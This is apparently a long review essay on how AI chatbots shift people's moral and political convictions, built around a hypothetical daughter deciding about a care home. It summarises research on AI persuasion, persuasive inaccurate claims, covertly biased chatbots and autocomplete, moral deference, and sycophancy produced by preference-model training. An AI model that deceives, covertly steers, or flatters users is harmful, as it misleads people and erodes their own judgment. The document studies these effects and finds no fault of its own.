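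*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Ordinary members of the public shifted people's views on UK policies by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. AI shifted them by about 13. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved to 9.7, a gain that could be due to chance, and remained about four points behind the AI.

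The daughter has presumably heard colleagues or the doctor argue for care homes. These results suggest that a chatbot instructed to persuade her would be harder to resist than any stranger she is likely to meet.

### How much is left later

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, the researchers asked 2,782 participants in September 2026 to rate the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

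Teng and colleagues thought their effects grew over two weeks. The political results suggest that the effects are more likely to fade, unless moral judgments behave quite differently. They also help explain why Sheen found no clear difference between her groups after eighteen weeks. An effect of 1.9 points out of 100 is about 0.15 points on a nine-point scale. If changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study would need more than 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and Sheen's had 350 in total.

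An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone kept a small part of the change in opinion, or that one person in twenty moved 38 points and stayed there. We can't tell which from the average, and the difference matters a good deal if people are losing convictions they live by.

A temporary change can also have permanent results. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. When the researchers offered them another bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity had already received the first donations. Similarly, if the daughter has to answer the care home by Friday, her old conviction might return only in the spring, after a new tenant has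 moved into her mother's flat.

### Facts, true and false

Tailoring arguments to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, made little difference in the 2025 study. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial rating and written reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. A chatbot would learn far more than this about the daughter from a month of nightly conversations. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by an estimated 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. But persuasiveness differed by 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage.

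Supplying facts made more difference. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to persuade, as did deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

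The 2026 study tested this more directly by slowing the AI down. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This doesn't prove that the extra claims gave the AI its advantage, because the slower AI also wrote fewer words and kept people waiting. But participants rated the slower AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less on how well they felt understood.

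Inaccurate claims could still persuade people. In the 2025 study, fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accurate to 62% when it was instructed to emphasise information. Lying did not seem to help in itself, since a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05).

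A chatbot might tell the daughter that four in five residents settle within three months, that carers at home often become depressed, and that falls are more common in private flats. She may well give in, and she would have trouble telling which of the three claims is false. Visiting the home down the road would help her a little.

New facts probably don't fully explain how chatbots change moral judgments, though. In Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas, the story specified what would happen if someone smothered the baby, so the chatbots had few new facts to offer. They still changed people's answers, presumably by changing how much weight people gave to facts they already had.

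### Influence that users do not notice

The chatbots in these studies argued openly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by contrast, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about two political topics. In a separate task, they played a mayor dividing a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and discussed their plan with the chatbot.

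People generally moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was not their own party's. On topics that conservatives tend to favour, the conservative chatbot multiplied Democrats' odds of a larger shift to the right by about 2.7, compared with the neutral one. It also led Democrats to take 5.7% of the budget away from education and give veterans 5.5% more. There were exceptions. On topics that liberals tend to favour, for example, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved members of both parties to the left. A chatbot can therefore shift opinion in one direction without being instructed to.

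The biased and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, but they brought up different considerations. The conservative one talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked about fairness and people in need. In the daughter's case, one chatbot might keep returning to how tired she is and another to who will be there at mealtimes. Even if both were polite and accurate, she could end up describing her decision in quite different words depending on which one she used.

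About 54% of those with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. Two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues published in *Science Advances* provide a better test. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an AI that kept offering to finish their sentences.

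In the first experiment, the suggestions favoured standardized testing in schools. People who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions had a larger effect than reading the same arguments in a list beforehand. The effect also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who never accepted a suggestion. In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance and then asked people to write about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure changed how far people shifted.

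Williams-Ceci suggests that people may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's points freshest in their minds. She did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations, and she measured only short-term effects. But the finding means that more kinds of conversation could affect people's convictions. The daughter might never ask a chatbot what she ought to do, but she might ask it to help with a message to her brother, type "Mum really needs", and see it offer "professional care".

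### Using deliberative polls as a standard

The experiments so far show that AI changes opinions, and those changes could be improvements. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to tell good influence from bad by comparing AI's influence with that of a process many people already trust.

That process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens on some proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the proposals in small groups, let them question competing experts, and then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, elections, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers drew 65 proposals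 from them, such as a wealth tax on the richest or a national holiday on election day.

They then asked 4,088 other Americans to rate proposals on one of twelve topics, from 0 to 10, before and after talking with one of six LLMs. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest discussed travel. The LLMs had no instruction to persuade. Participants opened with an editable message asking the LLM to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. This setup is the most relevant feature of the study for the daughter, because it is much closer to what she does than a debate with a chatbot that has picked a side.

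The benchmark correlates the average change on each proposal after a conversation with the average change on the same proposal in the original poll. Suppose a poll moved opinion on three proposals by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.5, and conversations with an LLM moved it by +0.4, 0 and −0.2. The LLM's effects are smaller but follow the same pattern, so it scores well. But a high correlation doesn't require the changes to match in size or direction. Changes of +1.4, +0.7 and +0.1 would correlate perfectly with the poll's, even though support for the third proposal rose after the conversations and fell in the poll.

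Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot doesn't by itself explain it. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings of political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points, but this counts moves in both directions, so it includes the ordinary variation when people answer the same question twice. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those produced by LLMs instructed to persuade.

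The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1, and they had very similar effects on opinion. When the researchers compared the models on each of the twelve topics, they found a significant difference on only one, targets for cutting emissions, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. People did notice differences in style. They rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most of the scales, but their opinions shifted about as much with either model. The comparison could easily have missed small differences, since only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

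The original political polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the conversations with LLMs did not. The spread of opinion shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the LLMs may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

### Whether the standard begs the question

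In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt introduce the benchmark by asking readers to grant "one reasonable assumption", that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion.

Not everyone who studies deliberation accepts this. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) does not treat a change of belief as desirable or undesirable in itself, because it could come from weighing other perspectives or from an AI's steering. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites the political scientist Michael Neblo, who argued in 2007 that the case for deliberative reforms depends on whether people change their minds in the right way, for example by giving each other reasons. Whether they did has to be checked for each poll. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept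 a version of this point for AI, saying that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

For emissions targets, the assumption is plausible. Few people know much about hydrogen fuel, and an afternoon with good briefing papers should improve their opinions about it. But suppose the organisers hold a poll on whether adult children should look after frail parents at home if they can. The briefing covers staffing levels, costs and carers' health. Participants discuss the question with strangers from other backgrounds, and average support falls from 7 to 5. A chatbot has the same effect on a different group, so it scores well on the benchmark.

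If the people who changed their minds had known something about abandonment that they couldn't explain to strangers, both the poll and the chatbot would have led them to give it up in the same way, so agreement between the two would not be evidence that this knowledge had survived. The benchmark can show that a chatbot distorts opinion in ways that public discussion does not, but it can't detect a fault they share. The dispute about practice-embedded convictions is over whether doing badly in open discussion counts against them, and using a good score to show that a chatbot had left people's moral knowledge intact would assume that it does.

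Hewitt and colleagues do not use it this way. They tested policy proposals, and they acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing. They also say that the ideal of deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions, such as Confucian and communitarian ones, might not share its idea of desirable influence. The daughter's conviction about her mother belongs to such a tradition.

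Some convictions do badly in discussion because they are false and somebody in the room can say why, so treating every such conviction as misunderstood wisdom would beg the question in the other direction. Discussion is also easier for inarticulate people than the objection suggests, because they can tell stories. *Beyond Polarization* cites a study of 65 people in eight groups, in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on opinions. The daughter could tell a group or a chatbot about her grandmother's last year, but only the group might include someone who had also nursed a parent.

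Averages can also hide a large change in a small group. If 5% of participants share the daughter's upbringing and their support falls from 9 to 5 while everyone else's stays the same, the overall average drops by only 0.2 points. Hewitt and colleagues found that their result held within political parties and among people with different initial opinions, but neither check would identify people who had learned a conviction from their way of life.

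Researchers could hold a second poll among family carers from one community and have experienced carers brief them. If the family carers kept the conviction when talking with each other but lost it among strangers, the same chatbot could pass one benchmark and fail the other. Someone would then have to argue which discussion is the better guide to what people owe their parents.

### What carries over to moral convictions

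AI would probably shift convictions like the daughter's less than it shifted political opinions in these experiments, because the researchers mostly chose opinions that could move. For the first part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support, to leave room for change. In the 2026 study, the debaters chose the stances they expected to argue most persuasively. Fisher and colleagues looked for obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900, so that people would have few prior opinions. Knowing more about an issue seems to offer some protection, at least against AI's persuasive advantage over humans. In the 2026 study, that advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

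Some political opinions are firmly held, though. People who support or oppose the death penalty often do so on moral grounds, and Scientific American reports that the biased writing assistant shifted attitudes on every topic. Still, a rating close to 0 or 100 is a poor guide to how firmly someone holds a view. In the 2025 study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's stance shifted by an average of 15.2 points, more than the average for all participants. They had further to move, but the result shows that disagreement alone did little to prevent a shift. It doesn't show how the chatbot would affect someone who had acted on a view every day for years.

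The finding about facts should apply to the parts of a conviction that depend on facts. The daughter believes that her mother would be lonely in a home, and a well-informed chatbot could change her mind about that as easily as about hydrogen. It would have more trouble using facts to change what she counts as abandonment. Fisher and colleagues' result about framing may be a better guide to how that could change, because a chatbot could alter which facts she thinks about without disputing any of them.

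The effect may fade faster for her than for the participants because she has aunts she trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 study that their human persuaders were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. But most participants discussed an issue only once, and she can return to the chatbot every evening. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

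## Whether users weigh the reasons or defer to the AI

A month of conversations with the chatbot could change the daughter's mind in two ways. The chatbot might mention that her mother now spends nine hours a day alone in the flat. The daughter compares this with her idea of abandonment and sees that keeping her mother at home now amounts to abandoning her. Or the chatbot might simply say that a care home would be best, and the daughter accepts this because she thinks it is probably right. She has reflected only in the first case. In the second, she has replaced one unexamined belief with another, which she doesn't know how to apply.

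The second case is moral deference. Deference is normal in other subjects. Landes and colleagues point out that when a physicist says there are more than four phases of matter, we believe her because she seems to know what she's talking about. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so. The difference needs explaining, because a reliable adviser should be able to pass on moral knowledge much as the physicist passes on physics.

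### Knowing and understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding. Someone can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. If she understands why, she can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and work out what to think when the facts change. Suppose a reliable chatbot tells a daughter that it is acceptable to move her mother to the care home down the road, and she takes its word. She may then know that the move is acceptable. But if it is acceptable only because she'll visit every evening, and she doesn't understand this, she won't see anything wrong with cutting her visits to once a week. Hills also thinks that acting well involves acting for the right reasons, which is hard for someone who has only the verdict.

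The daughter's original conviction gets a mixed result on this test, because she explains it badly but handles new cases well. When she said that the man with the television had abandoned his mother, she was responding to what he did, not working out what her aunts would say. So a practice-embedded conviction can involve a good deal of understanding even if its holder can't put it into words. A verdict borrowed from a chatbot might come with a fluent explanation but give her much less idea what to do next.

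In a 2014 paper, Robert Howell imagined an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions reliably, and argued that relying on it would still be a problem for virtue. A good person's moral beliefs are connected to what she feels and notices, whereas a belief she gets from the app may have little connection to either. For example, a man who learns from the app that he ought to see his mother on Sundays might go every week and never notice that she has stopped eating. Other philosophers object that deferring is inauthentic, or that people who defer contribute less to their community's moral thinking.

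These objections apply even if the machine gives good advice. Landes and colleagues add one that depends more on how LLMs work. They argue that an LLM produces statistically likely language without regard to whether it's true, so its recommendation is a poor reason to agree. Better models might weaken that objection, but they wouldn't resolve Howell's.

### When taking someone's word is reasonable

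Landes and colleagues accept that moral advice must have some place in life, or there would be no point in asking friends about a difficult situation. Often the friend only points out reasons. If she tells you not to buy a downhill mountain bike because your commute is five flat, paved miles, you can see for yourself that she's right, even if you think she knows nothing about bikes. On this view, the daughter can learn from a chatbot's reasons without having to trust it.

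Some philosophers go further and defend deference. Karen Jones described a man who was bad at recognising sexism and had good evidence that the women he lived with were better at it. It would have been strange for him to ignore their judgment until he could see the sexism himself. Paulina Sliwa has pointed out that people reasonably seek moral advice when they suspect self-interest is distorting their judgment. The daughter is in that position because the care home would free her evenings, so she might do better to trust a nurse who has known many such families.

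People who learn a practice also begin by deferring. As a child, the daughter took her mother's word that her grandmother shouldn't eat alone, and she came to see why after sitting with her grandmother for a few years. Deference can lead to understanding if the person goes on to do the thing herself and has someone to correct her. A chatbot's verdict that settles the matter offers little practice or correction.

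So deference is not always a fault. It is also a matter of degree, since a person can be partly convinced by an argument and partly reassured by who is making it. The objections apply best to people who defer habitually, or who could have seen the reasons themselves with a little more effort. Whether chatbot users are like this is an empirical question.

### Trolley advice without the arguments

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) follows up the same researchers' 2023 trolley study, which started much of this research. For the 2023 study, they asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, soon after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were in favor and others against. They then showed people one of its answers before asking for their own judgment. In the footbridge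 case, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to sacrifice the man thought it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against. When the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%.

Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants denied that ChatGPT's advice had influenced their answers. But one of the researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that even the judgments participants said they would have made without the advice differed depending on which advice they had read.

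ChatGPT's answers had included arguments, which may have persuaded people. To test this, Krügel and colleagues ran a second experiment in May 2023, in which some participants saw only the sentence containing the recommendation. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who afterwards correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many thought it right to push the man.

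| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference in any row, and the gaps were slightly larger without it. *Justification optional*, the published version of the experiment, suggests that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma, whoever it comes from.

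Krügel and colleagues also suspect that people rationalised afterwards. Among participants who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (4.31 versus 3.79, on a scale from 0 to 6), although the wording was the same. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the other group gave the adviser (2.79 versus 3.19). The researchers think these people accepted the advice first and then, since they didn't see a chatbot as much of a moral authority, justified accepting it by telling themselves that the advice made sense.

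This may be right, but Krügel and colleagues too quickly dismiss the possibility that people followed the advice because it seemed more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT. They reply that the groups could differ in this way only if random assignment had failed. But the label itself could change how people read the text. Someone who thinks of computers as impartial may find the same argument better if they think it comes from a computer. Krügel and colleagues' better evidence is that people found reasoned advice more plausible than unreasoned advice but followed it no more often, so plausibility doesn't seem to have been what moved them.

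A bigger limitation for the daughter's case is that participants gave no judgment before they read the advice, so some may have had no opinion on the footbridge dilemma to give up.

### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues used more ordinary problems. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, answered on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

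Their first study had 189 participants, who each read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as somewhat more reliable than the LLM (58 versus 51 out of 100), but the researchers detected no difference in how persuasive the two were. With a sample this small, they could have missed a ten-point difference.

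In the second study, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible advice, but the researchers had instructed it to give the rest useless advice that sounded useful. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, for example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then read advice on their original dilemma and answered again. They believed AdviceAI had just written this advice, but the researchers had taken it from the first study, so both groups read the same text.

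The interpretive dance advice badly damaged AdviceAI's reputation. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated its quality at −33 after the bad advice and 38 after the good, a difference of 3.4 standard deviations. But the bad advice had no detectable effect on persuasion. Among people who had seen good advice, the selfish and altruistic recommendations produced answers about 24 points apart. The published estimates imply a gap of about 29 points among those who had seen bad advice. AdviceAI's reputation partly recovered, which complicates this result. After it gave sensible advice about the dilemma, the low rating rose to roughly zero, still 30 points below the other group's.

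So people were not deferring to an adviser with a good track record. They might have been weighing its reasons, or they might have been accepting any advice that looked competent. The third study tried to separate these possibilities. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, and it then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

- with the good reasons from the earlier studies, such as that the uncle would probably understand
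- with no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the advice equally long
- with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200

Across the first two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards selfishness, from 25.3 to 16.9, with no significant difference between the groups. The absurd reasons instead moved people about 7 points towards altruism, a result Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted and treat cautiously. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing is obviously wrong with it, follow the recommendation.

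Even then, the recommendation didn't override people's own views. Their average answer was still well on the altruistic side.

### What a bare recommendation might do

The conclusion depends on good reasons making no difference to how far a recommendation moves people, and the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. The bare recommendation moved people by 6.9 points. The two groups together moved by about 8.4, so the group given good reasons must have moved by about 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −1 to 7, so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. Krügel and colleagues' larger experiment makes it more likely that the reasons added little, at least in a dilemma where everyone can see what is at stake.

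Even if they did add nothing, it wouldn't follow that people deferred, because a recommendation can prompt someone to look for reasons. Suppose a participant at first sides with her uncle without much thought. AdviceAI recommends selling online and restates the two prices. She wonders whether her uncle would mind about an old laptop, decides that he wouldn't, and moves the slider. She has changed her mind because of a reason, but the experiment would count her among those who deferred. The good reasons that AdviceAI gave the other group were also fairly obvious, so participants may not have needed anyone to supply them. In the footbridge case, for example, the question already includes the main reason for pushing the man.

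Participants' reports don't settle whether they weighed the reasons or deferred to the AI. They said good reasons made them rethink more than a bare recommendation did, which would suggest that people thought less when they got no reasons. But most also said AdviceAI hadn't affected their answer, and the 2023 trolley study gives little reason to trust people on that point.

Adding a group that gets the reasons without a recommendation would improve the design. Neither team included one. If people in such a group changed their views as much as the other participants did, deference wouldn't be needed to explain the change. Using reasons that participants couldn't easily think of themselves would also help. In the political experiments, chatbots that supplied facts were more persuasive than chatbots told only to persuade, possibly because people learn something new from facts but not from remarks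 about family trust. The daughter, for example, may not know that relatives can stay for dinner at the home, and a recommendation alone wouldn't lead her to think of it.

The third test is to change the case and ask again. Suppose the uncle has already promised the laptop to his daughter for her first week at college. Someone who decided to sell online because the uncle wouldn't mind now has a reason to return to their first answer. Someone who took AdviceAI's word has no reasons to apply to the new case, and will probably either repeat its verdict or ask it again. This would test moral understanding more directly than any rating, and would also show whether the daughter in the abandonment example can still use that concept.

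In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), people in Russia answered moral dilemmas after hearing a synthetic voice that they took to be an AI. The voice's answers usually went against what most people think right. Participants conformed more when the voice added a sentence or two of justification than when it gave only an answer. The difference was large (0.8 standard deviations), with about 41 people in each group. But it's hard to be sure what the scores mean, because the researchers measured conformity by how close people came to a control group's answers, even though they had designed the AI's answers to oppose that group's.

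If the result is real, it might be because the advice was unwelcome. In interviews, people who heard only the answers tended to dismiss the AI, and one called it a "soulless machine". Advice that offends people's moral sense, as "put your mother in a home" offends the daughter's, perhaps needs more defence than a recommendation to sell a laptop for more money.

### Who changes their mind

In Tamura and colleagues' study of trolley counterarguments, neither trust in AI nor experience of using an LLM predicted who would reverse their judgment. If people had deferred because they trusted AI, those who trusted it more should have been more likely to reverse. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. In the footbridge case, so were older people with lower scores on tests of cognitive ability. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these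 people may have used ChatGPT's argument to avoid thinking hard. It's also possible that people who find a decision difficult see good reasons on both sides, in which case it would be sensible for them to change their minds more easily.

Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), reports four studies in which AI and human advisers were about equally influential. In one, participants got advice from both at once. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who had given it. In another, people who had already made a decision were more likely to revise it if they found the opposing advice helpful. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice mainly to save effort. But people who had weighed the advice and found it sound would also call it helpful, as would people rationalising in the way Krügel and colleagues describe.

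People may also find it easier to move a slider toward advice than to act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to donate real money after talking to an AI, talking to a person, or getting no advice. They found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts and justification, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In the 2026 persuasion study, by contrast, people gave more to Save the Children after talking to an AI that was trying to persuade them to. An AI that only advises may have much less effect on what people do than one that tries to persuade them, whether they agree with it by weighing its reasons or by deferring to it.

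### Losing one's own judgment

Together, these experiments make it likely that some people adopt a chatbot's moral recommendation without being convinced by the reasons it gives. It is unknown how many of them have found reasons of their own. To the extent that people defer, Williams's account of how reflection destroys knowledge doesn't apply. His villagers lose a concept because they ask whether it is a good one to live by. A daughter who takes the chatbot's word hasn't asked that about the concept of abandonment. She still has the concept but didn't use it this time.

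A change of conviction is easier to undo when the user has deferred to the AI. In Moore's defence of Williams, people who have seen through a concept can't go back to it while they remember why they gave it up. Someone who deferred has no such obstacle. If an aunt tells the daughter the following week that she's making a terrible mistake, the daughter may well change back, since she has no argument of her own against her aunt's view. Landes and colleagues suspect, partly for this reason, that the effects in their studies were short-lived, but they didn't follow up with participants.

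The greater danger is habitual use. If the daughter asks the chatbot about the care home, then about what she owes her brother, and then about whether to tell her mother the truth, she could still say the right things about abandonment but become slower to notice it. This is the deskilling argument, and the experiments on deference support only its first step, because each gave participants at most a handful of exchanges with an adviser. To show that judgment declines, a study would have to run for months and test how well people sort new cases without help.

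The two worries also call for opposite remedies. Someone who fears that reflection will dissolve the daughter's conviction should want a chatbot that asks her fewer general questions, while someone who fears deference should want one that withholds its verdict and makes her do the thinking, much as Lara and Deckers proposed. A chatbot that asked about cases and offered no recommendation might satisfy both. For example, it could ask, "Who would sit with her in the evenings?" The daughter could answer that without a theory of abandonment, and she would have no verdict to defer to.

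## How agreeable chatbots can strengthen the views users already hold

Everyday chatbots seldom hold back like that. If the daughter writes that she could never leave her mother with strangers, a chatbot may well reply that her devotion is admirable and that she knows her mother best. She might then end the conversation surer of her conviction. On this rival hypothesis, chatbots that nobody has instructed to persuade will mostly entrench convictions, because they tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

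But a flattering chatbot won't always support the user's conviction. Suppose the daughter writes, after a bad night, that she has asked the home down the road for a price and feels like a terrible daughter. The same chatbot will probably reassure her that she has done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give a similar example in which a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective and self-image, whether or not the chatbot agrees with what the user literally said.

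The daughter's conviction is hard to live by, so social sycophancy might strengthen it on evenings when she is proud of looking after her mother and weaken it on evenings when she wants permission to stop.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

After an LLM's initial training on text, developers adjust it to give better answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of doing this. Developers collect people's judgments of the model's answers and train a separate "preference model" to predict them. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, the preference model will learn to give higher scores to answers that tell them so.

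Training can turn people's slight preference for flattery into a chatbot's strong tendency to flatter. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A preference model trained on those choices will score flattery a little higher, and a chatbot trained to maximize that score may then flatter people almost every time.

People seem to like flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. About 55% most wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to,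 while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

It is less clear how far preference models pass on users' liking for flattery. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, for example by deciding a moral question for her. They generated 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the best. If the model favoured answers that took over the user's judgment, these should have become more common as it selected from more answers, but their frequency changed little. Taking over someone's judgment isn't quite the same as flattering her, but the result suggests that a preference model need not reproduce everything users enjoy. This one had also been trained to favour honesty and avoiding harm. Developers now also train chatbots partly on written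 principles, which could discourage flattery.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 LLMs, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of messages. Among the replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done or planned to do, they measured the share of each model's replies that endorsed it.

- On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human advisers had endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which appears to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87%.
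- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and where readers had voted that they did, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The last figure covers only the replies that took a clear side, about 1,430 of 6,560 for a typical model. A model that endorsed the act in 47% of those replies endorsed only roughly one in ten of all the acts. The Reddit figure also includes some disagreement unrelated to flattery, since a chatbot that never flattered anyone might still give a milder verdict than the voters. The models were older than those most people use now, so current rates could be quite different.

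Still, agreement from such a chatbot is weak evidence that a person is right. Suppose the daughter has shouted at her brother for refusing a night shift, and thinks it 50% likely that she was in the right. A chatbot sides with 51% of people who are in the wrong, as in the Reddit test, and with 90% of people who are in the right (an invented figure). Its support should raise her estimate to only about 64%. Support from a blunt aunt who sided with 90% of people in the right and 10% of those in the wrong would justify raising it to 90%. The daughter is unlikely to know these rates, so she may give both opinions equal weight.

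### What agreement does to people's sense of being right

Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated how far they had been in the right, from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table shows the average rating in the affirmed group minus the average in the criticised group.

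| Experiment | Participants | "In the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The published percentages for the last experiment imply averages of about 4.2 in the criticised group and 5.2 in the flattered group. In their messages to the other person, about 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones.

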